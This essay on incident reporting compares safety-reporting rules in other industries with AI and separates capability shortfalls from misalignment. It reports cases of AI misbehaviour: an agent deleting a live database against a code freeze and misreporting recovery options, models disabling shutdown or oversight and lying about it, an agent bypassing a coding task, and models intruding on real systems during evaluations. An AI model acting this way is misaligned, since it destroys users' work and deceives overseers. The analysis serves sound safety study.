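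A capability shortfall matters to safety only when it creates a hazard in a particular use. Mistaking a road sign for a vehicle is dangerous in an emergency braking system but a nuisance in a phone app that labels holiday photographs. From a record containing only "the model misclassified a road sign", readers can't tell which of these happened.

ISO's measures for vehicles already on the road include monitoring for such incidents, although what companies must report to regulators varies by industry. The details of the standard may also change, because ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a second edition that has been a working draft since July 2026.

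### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. Its first edition appeared in January 2025. Within days, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), based largely on Leveson's work. Dobbe argued that the report mistook the reliability of models for safety. He wrote that a developer can assess a model's reliability by looking at the model alone, whereas safety depends on the users, operators, rules and other systems around it.

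Dobbe gives an example for each half of Leveson's claim. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority, so reliability is not sufficient for safety. Weather models used in aviation make wrong predictions, but pilots train for sudden changes and receive real-time measurements, so perfect reliability is not necessary for safety either.

The weather example is more useful here because it shows a real capability shortfall that the surrounding system normally keeps from causing an accident. The facial recognition example is less damaging to the 2025 report because the report had a separate category for malicious use. Dobbe also relies on the report's statement that no current method could "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe" actions. That seems weak evidence, since the statement is about how dependable the safeguards are and doesn't equate reliability with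 safety. The report's glossary is better evidence because it defined an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), partly addresses this criticism. It lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. Its glossary now defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, through either misuse or malfunction, and has a separate entry for reliability. It also defines a method, associated with Leveson, for analysing hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system as well as from individual failures. But the glossary still describes an AI system as models combined with components such as a chat interface. Dobbe had complained that the equivalent definition in 2025 left out people.

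The 2026 edition's grouping of risks is more awkward for record keepers because it puts "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" together as the two subsections of "risks from malfunctions", one of its three main categories. The first subsection covers invented legal citations, arithmetic mistakes, buggy code and agents that mishandle their tools. The second covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios would require systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity.

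Bengio and colleagues distinguish severe loss-of-control scenarios from present-day cases of unintended behavior, for which they refer readers back to reliability. The distinction does not depend on whether the system could have done what it failed to do. On that reading, an agent that deletes a database against clear instructions belongs with a chatbot that gets a sum wrong. Rabanser and colleagues similarly cite the Replit deletion as an example of unreliability. Under loss of control, Bengio and colleagues include laboratory experiments in which models disabled oversight and then made false statements about it, which they treat as early signs of the relevant capabilities.

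The grouping is reasonable for a report about risks, where the potential severity of harm matters. It would work poorly for classifying incidents by cause in a registry, because "reliability" would include both capability shortfalls and a good deal of misbehavior.

### When the uses are not fixed

The best reply to Dobbe is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot meet his standard. A brake manufacturer knows its brakes will go on a vehicle, but one customer may use a general-purpose model to plan meals while another uses it to sort hospital patients by urgency. If safety depends on the use, and the uses are not fixed, reliability may be all the developer can measure.

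Bengio and colleagues note that developers working in open-ended settings typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how the same difficulty affects safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. In aerospace or rail, such an argument is largely settled once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements. But when a company builds on someone else's AI model, the model may change after the company has approved it. Khlaaf (2023), who wants AI developers to adopt hazard analysis, acknowledges in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that many techniques for building confidence in ordinary software do not transfer to machine learning.

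The reply proves less than it seems to, because reliability also depends on the particular use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats the term as meaningful only with a clear definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. Leveson similarly says that nothing can count as a failure unless someone has stated or assumed requirements. Before release, a developer therefore measures performance on test tasks that somebody chose. The results are useful, and a model that invents fewer facts is probably better for most purposes, but they do not establish the model's reliability in every setting where people will use it.

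Developers also know more about how their models are used than the reply implies. They know that people ask chatbots for medical advice and that lawyers use them to draft briefs. Dobbe argues that once a type of malfunction has appeared in use, developers can foresee it and should share responsibility for preventing it. That seems right, at least for common uses, and it gives developers a reason to collect reports of cases where their models' weaknesses have caused trouble.

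Dobbe himself goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggesting simpler, more specialized systems for many safety-critical settings. This may be good advice for a hospital choosing software, but it is little help to a developer whose general-purpose model people already use in hospitals.

Such a developer can still do more than count errors. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. For an AI agent, comparable measures might include limited permissions, backups and an easy way to stop it. Rabanser and colleagues propose metrics, some of which test whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is less confident on the tasks it fails. Developers can run these tests on sample tasks without knowing every eventual use, and the results give some evidence of whether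 a model is more like detector A or detector B.

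## How other industries record faults that hurt no one

Regulators in older industries have long had to deal with faults like detector A's safe stops. They can't read a report of every fault, but they want to hear about dangerous ones before someone dies. Each regulator has its own test for which harmless faults a company must report.

| | What triggers a report | Who reports | Where it goes | Main use |
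|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft: service difficulty report | A fault on a fixed list, or any other that may endanger an aircraft | Airlines and charter operators, with related rules for manufacturers and repair stations | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Finding hazards and checking that repairs and redesigns worked |
| US medical devices: malfunction report | A malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred | Manufacturers; importers tell the manufacturer | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Finding dangerous products before they injure more people |
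| European medicines: lack of effect | Normally no individual report, with exceptions such as vaccines | The company that holds the authorization to sell the medicine | The EU's database of suspected adverse reactions | Detecting changes in a medicine's benefits and risks |
| Self-driving cars in California: system failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Companies testing with a driver in the car | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Assessing how well a company's cars perform on the road |

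### Aircraft

eCFR's *Service difficulty reports*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, is the current rule for charter and commuter operators. It lists 16 kinds of fault, including engine shutdowns in flight, brake problems on the ground, and cracks larger than the manufacturer or the FAA accepts. Operators must also report any other fault that they think has endangered an aircraft or may do so.

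One of the listed faults is a false fire warning, which might lead the crew to shut down a healthy engine or take the next warning less seriously.

An earlier rule had only the general clause, according to an internal FAA order, *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024). After complaints that the clause was too ambiguous, the aviation authority of the time added a list and kept the original wording.

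Operators have 96 hours after each daily reporting period to submit their reports, and must do so even if some details are missing. The report includes the apparent cause if known, such as wear, a design deficiency or a staff mistake, but operators must report regardless of the cause.

Less serious faults and more serious events are reported separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), airlines also file a monthly summary of flights interrupted by mechanical trouble, even when the trouble was too minor for a service difficulty report. Accidents, broadly events with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, go to the National Transportation Safety Board for investigation.

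Pilots and air traffic controllers can voluntarily send confidential reports of near misses and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system so that reports don't go to the agency that issues penalties. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers.

A cracked wing and a misheard instruction therefore usually go into different records. An AI agent would be hard to place in this scheme because it is equipment that makes some of the same mistakes as a crew member.

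In aviation, a manufacturer does not have to tell the FAA about a defect in a product that has not yet left its quality system. The AI equivalent would be a weakness that a developer finds and fixes before release. But airlines must report failures of emergency evacuation equipment, even those that happen during training, testing or maintenance. An FAA order calls this equipment "the last line of defense in an emergency". A slide that does not inflate in a drill has endangered nobody, but passengers would have depended on it in a fire.

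The same argument applies to software that monitors AI models. A rule modeled on the one for evacuation equipment would cover both a log reviewer that performs poorly and a model that deceives its monitoring, while SB 53 covers at most the deception.

The FAA's experience also shows that a reporting system can deteriorate while the legal duty to report stays in force. In 2011, the agency canceled the order that governed how it handled these reports and did not immediately replace it. Staff kept handling them partly out of habit. The FAA says its management of the data became "very inconsistent" after a reorganization, and the 2024 order was an attempt to correct this.

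### Medical devices

The US rule for medical devices has the clearest test of the four. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies when a device has malfunctioned and a repeat of the malfunction, in that device or a similar one, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

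The Gray Sheet's *Device malfunctions during routine maintenance are reportable* describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to Zoll Medical, which makes defibrillators, about two faults that occurred during routine maintenance. One machine discharged when someone pressed only one of its discharge buttons. Another shut down after three discharges although its batteries were good. The FDA said Zoll should have reported both faults because a recurrence would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury.

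The device rule is based on what could happen if the fault recurs, when a patient may be attached. The AI Incident Database's test for near harm instead depends on whether something outside the system prevented harm when the fault occurred. Presumably no patient was attached to either defibrillator, so nobody was nearly harmed. The database's editors would probably file a comparable AI fault as an issue.

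The recurrence test also gives a more sensible answer than the near-harm rule for the agent that tried and failed to copy private files to an outside server. The agent might get the command right next time, and then someone would lose their privacy. A version of the test that covered privacy harms would include the event whether the agent was confused or disobedient.

The test's weak point is the word "likely". The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote", which is a much lower threshold than "likely" in its ordinary sense.

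The scale of AI use creates a further problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong dose in one of every 10,000 answers to medical questions. Most users check the answer or ignore it, so only one wrong dose in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. If the error happened once more, a serious injury would be unlikely, with a chance of 0.1%. But if people ask the chatbot 100 million medical questions a week, it will give 10,000 wrong doses and cause about 10 serious injuries every week.

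An AI version of the rule would have to specify whether "recur" means one more occurrence or all the occurrences expected over some period. The distinction rarely matters to a defibrillator manufacturer, because a defibrillator that shuts down during a cardiac arrest is dangerous every time. For a widely used AI model, it is better to count all expected occurrences, although this requires an estimate of how often the error happens.

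### Medicines

Drug safety systems mainly collect adverse reactions, which are harmful and unintended responses to a medicine. If someone takes a pill for a headache and the headache continues, the medicine did not work, but it did not cause an adverse reaction. This is the closest equivalent in the four industries to a harmless capability shortfall.

Under European Medicines Agency guidance on monitoring medicines after they go on sale, companies should record reports of a lack of therapeutic effect and follow up any that are incomplete. They normally should not submit these reports to the EU's database as individual safety cases. Instead, they discuss them where relevant in the periodic safety reports for each product.

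The guidance makes exceptions for products such as vaccines, contraceptives and medicines for life-threatening diseases. A company may have to submit an individual report on one of these products within 15 days even if the patient had no adverse reaction.

The exceptions matter because these products can endanger people simply by not working. Someone whose headache pill fails will notice and can take something else, but someone whose contraceptive fails may not find out until she is pregnant, and she may have taken a risk she would otherwise have avoided. A vaccinated person usually can't tell that the vaccine did not work until they catch the disease. A patient with a severe infection will notice that an antibiotic is not working, but might die before a doctor can try another.

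The vaccines chapter of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* covers efficacy as part of its discussion of changes in the balance between a product's benefits and risks.

Even within the exceptions, not every failure is worth an individual report. Under the EMA's guidance, a company should not submit a case in which a doctor treated a life-threatening infection with an antibiotic that was never suitable for the bacterium. The company should submit the case if the antibiotic used to work against that bacterium and a resistant strain seems to have emerged. The first case reveals little about the medicine that doctors did not already know, whereas the second might affect how they treat the next patient.

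Something similar would be a reasonable rule for AI. Most unhelpful answers are like the headache pill, because the user can see that they are no good and look elsewhere. The exceptions would be systems people rely on to notice a danger, where they can't easily tell when one has been missed, such as software that watches for intruders on a network or flags patients who need urgent care. A miss by one of these systems is purely a capability shortfall and may hurt nobody on a given day, but there is a good case for reporting it individually, especially if the system used to catch that kind of danger.

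### Self-driving cars

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions and, separately, disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. An obvious way to rank the companies was to divide the miles each had driven by its number of disengagements.

The DMV abolished disengagement reports when it updated its rules on April 28, 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The count included routine and precautionary takeovers as well as takeovers after system failures, so it partly measured how a company ran its tests.

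This could mislead. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the second tells them to wait until something has clearly gone wrong.

| | Cautious company | Less cautious company |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 50 | 10 |
| Of which system failures | 5 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per system failure | 20,000 | 10,000 |

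The less cautious company looks five times better when judged by disengagements, although its system fails twice as often. A company could also improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Even the last row is a fair comparison only if both companies drive on similar roads, since driving 100,000 miles in a city center is harder than driving the same distance in a quiet suburb.

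The DMV took much of its reasoning from comments by the self-driving industry, which had an obvious interest in getting rid of an unflattering statistic. But the argument holds up whoever made it, and the DMV replaced the old count instead of simply dropping it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out what companies must now report when they test on public roads:

- Collisions in California, using the crash reports that companies file with the federal road safety agency.
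- System failures, for tests with a driver. The company must report each time the driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilizations, for tests without a driver. The report includes how long the car was stuck and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.
- Hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must lose at least 3 meters per second of speed, with a deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.
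- Miles driven in autonomous mode, listed separately for tests with and without a driver.

Except for collision reporting, these duties are monthly and began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026.

The braking threshold is higher than the one the DMV first proposed. The department worried that a lower threshold would fill the record with harmless maneuvers in which the car had responded well, and that the public would read them as signs of danger.

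For system failures, companies must report every qualifying takeover even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This is stricter than the device rule, under which the manufacturer first judges whether a recurrence would be dangerous. The stricter rule makes sense for cars because a company can usually find some simulation in which its car would have caused no harm.

The new rule may leave out some failures that matter. It defines a system failure as a "malfunction", but a car can misjudge a cyclist's path even when every part is working as designed. ISO 21448 was written to cover limits of that kind. The DMV may read "malfunction" broadly, since its definition also covers situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the report form allows for causes such as weather and the actions of other road users. If the DMV reads the word narrowly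 and a driver takes over just in time to avoid hitting the cyclist, the monthly report will omit a near miss that the old count would have included.

### What carries over to AI

The recurrence test works well for AI systems that have a settled use. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients by urgency can say what a failure would look like, how many patients the model has assessed, and what would probably happen if it made the same mistake again. The developer of the underlying model usually can't, because the same mistake might next occur in a hospital or in someone's homework. This is an argument for placing at least part of the duty to report on the organization that deploys the model. In aviation, both manufacturers and operators already report faults.

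Other parts of the test are harder to apply to AI. Under UTMB's policy, a device malfunctions when it does not meet its performance specifications, which include all the claims on its label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. A general-purpose model rarely has such specifications. Its developer may publish benchmark scores and a notice that the model can make mistakes, but a wrong answer is consistent with both.

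A fixed use does not entirely solve this problem. Suppose a company advertises that its AI system finds 95% of the tumors in scans. A hospital that sees it miss one tumor in 20 is getting what the company promised, so it is unclear whether any single miss is a malfunction. If the system starts to miss one in 10, something has gone wrong, but no individual case will show it. The same is true of contraceptives, which have a known failure rate even when people use them correctly. Individual reports are useful partly because an unusual number of them might reveal a defective batch.

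Detecting a change in how often a system fails requires knowing how much it was used. California collects the mileage of self-driving test cars for this reason. An airline can count its flights. General-purpose AI has no comparable unit. A "task" might be a one-line question or a day of programming, and a model may fail more often because people have started giving it harder tasks, even if it has not become worse.

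In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give an example of how far developers are from a common measure. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means undermining a user's own judgment, in fewer than one in 1,000. Gomez and colleagues note that the two companies describe overlapping but different problems. One figure is also a share of users and the other a share of conversations, so nobody could use them to tell which product is safer.

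Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from finance, where companies compare their fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For a continuous AI harm, they argue, the useful trigger is "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution". They propose this because they tested their own incident escalation framework on ten cases and found that criteria written for single events, including their own, fit continuous harms badly. They do not report a trial of the proposal.

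Their idea would probably suit capability shortfalls at least as well as the harms they had in mind, because a shortfall in a popular model also tends to produce a steady stream of similar errors. It lets a developer compare a model with its own past record, without needing a unit that works for the whole industry. But a stable error rate can still be too high. An alarm that responds only to change would never go off for a chatbot that causes 10 serious injuries every week, so the tolerance would also need an absolute limit.

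Developers should be wary of using the number of times people stop or overrule an AI agent as a substitute for a proper count of failures. Companies that run agents can collect this number automatically, and it resembles a count of near misses. It is also very similar to the disengagement count used for self-driving cars. A company whose engineers interrupt an agent at the first sign of trouble would have worse numbers than one whose engineers have stopped watching.

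## Telling what a system could not do from what it did not do

Unlike a defibrillator that shuts down although its batteries are good, an AI model that fails at a task may have been able to do it and done something else instead. What the developer should do next depends on which happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models act as they do, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs something stronger and more expensive.

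Alignment researchers have several definitions that distinguish what a system could not do from what it could do but did not. Applying them to a particular failure usually requires experiments that someone with only a news story cannot run.

### Motives and abilities

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Teaching the assistant more would make them more useful but not, in Christiano's sense, more aligned.

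Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behavior because the assistant was trying to get what the operator wanted and was wrong about what that was. An aligned assistant would also decide whether to ask first by weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge that too.

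A registry that recorded only the purchase would have the same entry for an assistant who knew about the oranges but bought apples because they were closer.

Christiano describes his definition as very imprecise. One difficulty is that nobody is sure what counts as a motive in an AI system. A motive can't simply be whatever training rewarded, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and people do not generally aim to maximize it. The question may not be meaningful for very weak systems, since a program that cannot recognize its operator is neither trying nor failing to try to do what the operator wants.

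Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, defines capability and alignment without referring to motives. In *What is the alignment problem?*, he writes that a system is capable of a task if it could do the task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. When a system does not do what someone intended, the problem is therefore capability, alignment or both.

Leike's definition is harder to apply to the apples. The assistant was physically able to buy oranges, which suggests an alignment problem. But it did not know the operator wanted them, and it seems more natural to treat missing knowledge as a limit on what the assistant could do.

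Leike also explains why the distinction is hard to apply. To show that a system is misaligned, someone has to prove that it could have done the task it didn't do, which is generally very hard. He gives the example of a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or their employer may have told them not to give it, and the caller has no way to tell which.

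If a system fails at a task but succeeds at it repeatedly under other conditions, it has the ability. Proving that a system lacks an ability is harder, because however often it fails, someone may later find a better way to prompt it. A report that a system "could not" do something therefore often means that nobody has yet shown that it could.

### The Codex test

The best-known attempt to turn this into something measurable comes from the paper that introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, consider a case where the user would prefer output A and the model produces output B. They call the model misaligned if it meets two conditions:

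- It is capable of producing A.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model that fails because it lacks the ability is "just incompetent". The two conditions are essentially those for misbehavior, which is the safer word for an individual event because a model can meet both without anyone having established what it was trying to do.

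Chen and colleagues call a model "capable" if a better prompt, a small amount of extra training or a direct change to its internals would bring out an ability it already has. They also call it capable if it can do another task that requires the ability. For example, a model that reliably finds the mistakes in other people's sums can presumably add. The definition depends on the difference between bringing out an ability and adding a new one, but that difference is not sharp because enough extra training will teach a model many new abilities.

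They tested Codex on 158 programming problems, each with a task description and tests for checking solutions. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution containing a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Before each problem, they showed Codex either no examples or three solved examples from the other problems, which were all correct or all subtly buggy. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

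Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to Codex having learned to continue code the way its training data would. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that is good at predicting code will reproduce the bugs. The test for misalignment is what the user wants, and a programmer with a bug in their file does not want another one. The behavior therefore counts as misalignment, though someone could object that Codex was doing exactly what OpenAI had trained it to do.

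This is fairly good evidence that Codex could have done better, because the problems were the same in every condition and only the examples changed. The evidence that Codex could detect what the user wanted is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little extra training would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not report doing that training.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also considers whether Codex wrote worse code after seeing buggy examples because they were unfamiliar input, which often degrades a model's output. In that case, Codex would not have been capable of writing good code after seeing them. The paper judges this unlikely to be a large factor, since the public code that Codex learned from contains many similar bugs.

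Later work shows how easily a similar result can be interpreted differently. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports tests in which models had to finish half-written programs. Four models solved 41.1% to 54.9% of one set of problems when the half-written program was sound, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The paper mostly describes this as a failure to cope with the bug, and conjectures that the models overlook small changes in the code or can't find a way around the bug.

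Whether that was misbehavior depends on what the models could have done instead. Comparing their results with the success rate of around 50% for finishing sound programs would overstate how much ability they left unused, because that task is easier. With no half-written program, they solved only 3.9% to 9.3% of the problems, which is roughly what they could have achieved by ignoring the buggy code and starting again. On that comparison, misbehavior could account for only a small part of the drop.

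A third explanation is that models repeat particular mistakes from their training data. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code that had contained bugs in real software projects. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones.

All these models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the design of the Codex experiment is still useful. The experimenters changed something that should not have affected the problem's difficulty and checked whether performance changed anyway.

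### When users want several things

The Codex test has a gap, because users rarely want only one thing. Suppose someone wants a program that works, is short and is easy to read. The model writes a short, readable program with a bug, although it could have written a longer one without the bug and can tell that people prefer working code to buggy code. If A is "working code" and B is "buggy code", the model meets both conditions for misalignment.

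A user prefers working code only if everything else is equal, so failing to write it is not enough to show that a model is misaligned. An investigator would have to show that the model could have done better on the user's preferences as a whole, and that it understood how the user would trade one off against another.

This hardly affects the Codex result, since there is no sign that the buggy programs were better in some other way. It matters more for agents that work unsupervised for hours. An agent that skips a slow set of tests may be balancing speed against caution much as its user usually would. Cases with an explicit instruction are easier to judge, because "do not change the live database" leaves little room for such a trade-off.

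A single example can also wrongly suggest that a model understands what people want. A model that guesses at random will sometimes guess right, and an investigator could pick out those guesses. Evidence that a system can tell what its user wants should therefore come from many cases.

### Two ways to fail in new conditions

Engineers usually measure robustness on one scale, by how well a system works in conditions unlike those it trained in. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) argues for two scales, one for capabilities and one for alignment. In new conditions, a system may lose its capabilities and achieve nothing useful, or it may keep them and competently pursue an objective its developer did not intend, like the drone that has learned to shoot people in hats. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey reported what they called the first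 explicit demonstrations of the second kind of failure in agents trained through rewards.

On this view, greater robustness isn't always an improvement. If a system has learned the wrong objective, its developer may prefer that it become completely confused in unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik considers competent pursuit of the wrong objective generally more dangerous, since a sufficiently capable system might resist being shut down. He acknowledges that there is no obvious way to measure the two scales separately.

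The distinction is hard to draw because behavior depends on both objective and ability, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Suppose a robot can turn left to collect 2 points or right to collect 10, but the 10 points are eight moves away. It turns left. It may be trying to collect as many points as possible but able to plan only five moves ahead, so it never finds the 10 points. Or it may plan well and have learned to prefer the left. An observer who assumes that the robot plans perfectly will conclude that it prefers the left, and will be wrong if its planning is poor.

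To find out whether the robot turns left because of its planning or its objective, an investigator has to change something, for example by letting it plan ten moves ahead. Watching it make the same turn a thousand times would not be enough. If it turns right after the change, the problem was its planning, and if it still turns left, the objective is the more likely explanation. The test assumes that the extra planning did not change what the robot was trying to do.

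In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one participant suggested robots with limited search as a clear example of a capability failure, but conceded that there seems to be no fully principled way to separate an imperfect agent's abilities from its preferences. The participant argued that people can often tell them apart in practice by giving the system extra training or different prompts. Another participant proposed measuring competence by inferring an objective from the system's behavior, then finding how much training a new system needs to perform equally well on it. This would help compare systems, but inferring the objective would still require an assumption about how competently the original system pursued it.

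The practical answer seems right, since nobody needs a complete theory of motives to find out that a robot can't plan far enough ahead.

### How an investigation can proceed

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers found more benign explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow it. They apparently did this because they were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, although it looked like self-preservation. The behavior disappeared when researchers told them that the shutdown instruction had priority.

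The essay also describes an investigation in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to complete a simple coding task, but many existing errors blocked its work. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by working around the block instead of fixing the errors.

If the model was avoiding work, it should have left errors unfixed less often when there were fewer of them, and it did. Inability could also explain that result, because fewer errors make the task easier. But the model fixed all the errors in other runs, so it had the ability. To check whether it had misunderstood the task, the investigators described the situation to it as if it concerned someone else. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay, but it never did.

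Finally, they let the model choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. The model was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that it was lazy, but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, by which they meant knowingly acting against the developer's wishes. The cheating was still misbehavior under the Codex conditions, because neither condition requires a cover-up.

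### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Ozy Brennan's *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* classifies hallucinations as misalignment, although they look like capability shortfalls. Brennan argues that training rewards a model for guessing, since a guess is sometimes right, but not for admitting that it doesn't know.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing, so guessing raises its expected score even when *p* is 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, guessing earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 75% for a 3-point penalty.

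Whether a hallucination passes the Codex test depends on what A is. If A is the correct answer, a model that never learned the fact can't produce it, and the failure is a capability shortfall. If A is "I don't know", nearly any chatbot can produce it, so the result depends on whether the model could tell that it was guessing. Many hallucinations are probably both kinds of failure, because the model could not answer the question but could have admitted this.

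Brennan adds that patterns of activity associated with lying appear inside models when they hallucinate. If that holds generally, it is good evidence that models can distinguish their hallucinations from true statements. But the patterns might instead reflect low confidence, and a model may be unsure of a statement without representing it as false.

If a model states lower confidence in its false answers than in its true ones, or admits ignorance much more often when the prompt penalizes wrong answers, that would be evidence of misbehavior. Equal confidence in true and false answers, with no improvement however the question is worded, would be evidence of incapacity. Such a model has a false belief, or something like one.

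This affects how to classify the citations that a chatbot invented for a lawyer. The chatbot might have been able to tell that it had not found a precedent. Most people would first classify the error as something it could not get right, since no chatbot can find a precedent that does not exist.

### The deleted database

Replit's agent would have needed no skill to leave the live database alone during the code freeze, and Brennan's essay makes the same point about coding agents in general, which are capable of not deleting files. When the complaint is that a system did something it should not have, it could almost always have refrained. The classification then depends on whether the system could tell that its user wanted it to refrain.

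Brennan allows that it sometimes can't. An agent that is sincerely trying to help may not grasp which files its user wants to keep.

In the Replit case, these findings would favor incapacity:

- The instruction about the freeze was no longer in the text that the agent could read.
- The agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy.
- Fresh copies of the model, given the same text, did not recognize that the deletion would break the freeze.

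Misbehavior would be more likely if the instruction was still in the agent's context, if it appeared in the agent's reasoning before the deletion, or if fresh copies of the agent consistently identified the deletion as forbidden. The incident could also involve both a capability failure and misbehavior. The agent may have misread empty query results as a sign that the database was broken, then tried to repair it despite recognizing that the freeze ruled out changes. This explanation fits the public account fairly well, but that account relies heavily on text the agent produced afterwards.

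The agent's false statement that restoring the data would not work raises the same question. The agent was probably guessing if it had never checked for backups, but the statement would be much harder to excuse if it had found a working one.

Only someone with the full record could run these tests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the complete message history and copies of the file system, and warns that even these may not be enough to reproduce an event in which the model used live outside services.

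### Anthropic's intrusions

Anthropic's security tests show how much an investigation can add when the developer does have the record. Anthropic told Claude models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, leaned towards treating the incidents as an operational failure and called the models' false belief arguably reasonable. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

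The full assessment followed on September 9 and added a fourth incident. Anthropic acknowledged in it that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. Its investigators replayed the runs from various points, changed the evidence the models saw and asked them questions. The table gives the main results for the three models they studied in depth.

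| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it described its surroundings | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence that it could tell | Separate copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real; the model did so for 1% during the run | Separate copies judged 66% to be real; the model did so for 31% while deliberating | It conceded that it lacked permission every time investigators asked who had granted it |
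| What stopped it in replays | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | An explicit note prohibiting access |

The gap between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5 is striking, but the two figures come from different conditions. The separate copies saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who had received that assurance would reasonably need more convincing. Investigators also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while nobody asked the model during the run. The model's silence explains only part of the gap, because it described 72% of the evidence as simulated and did not address the question for 27%.

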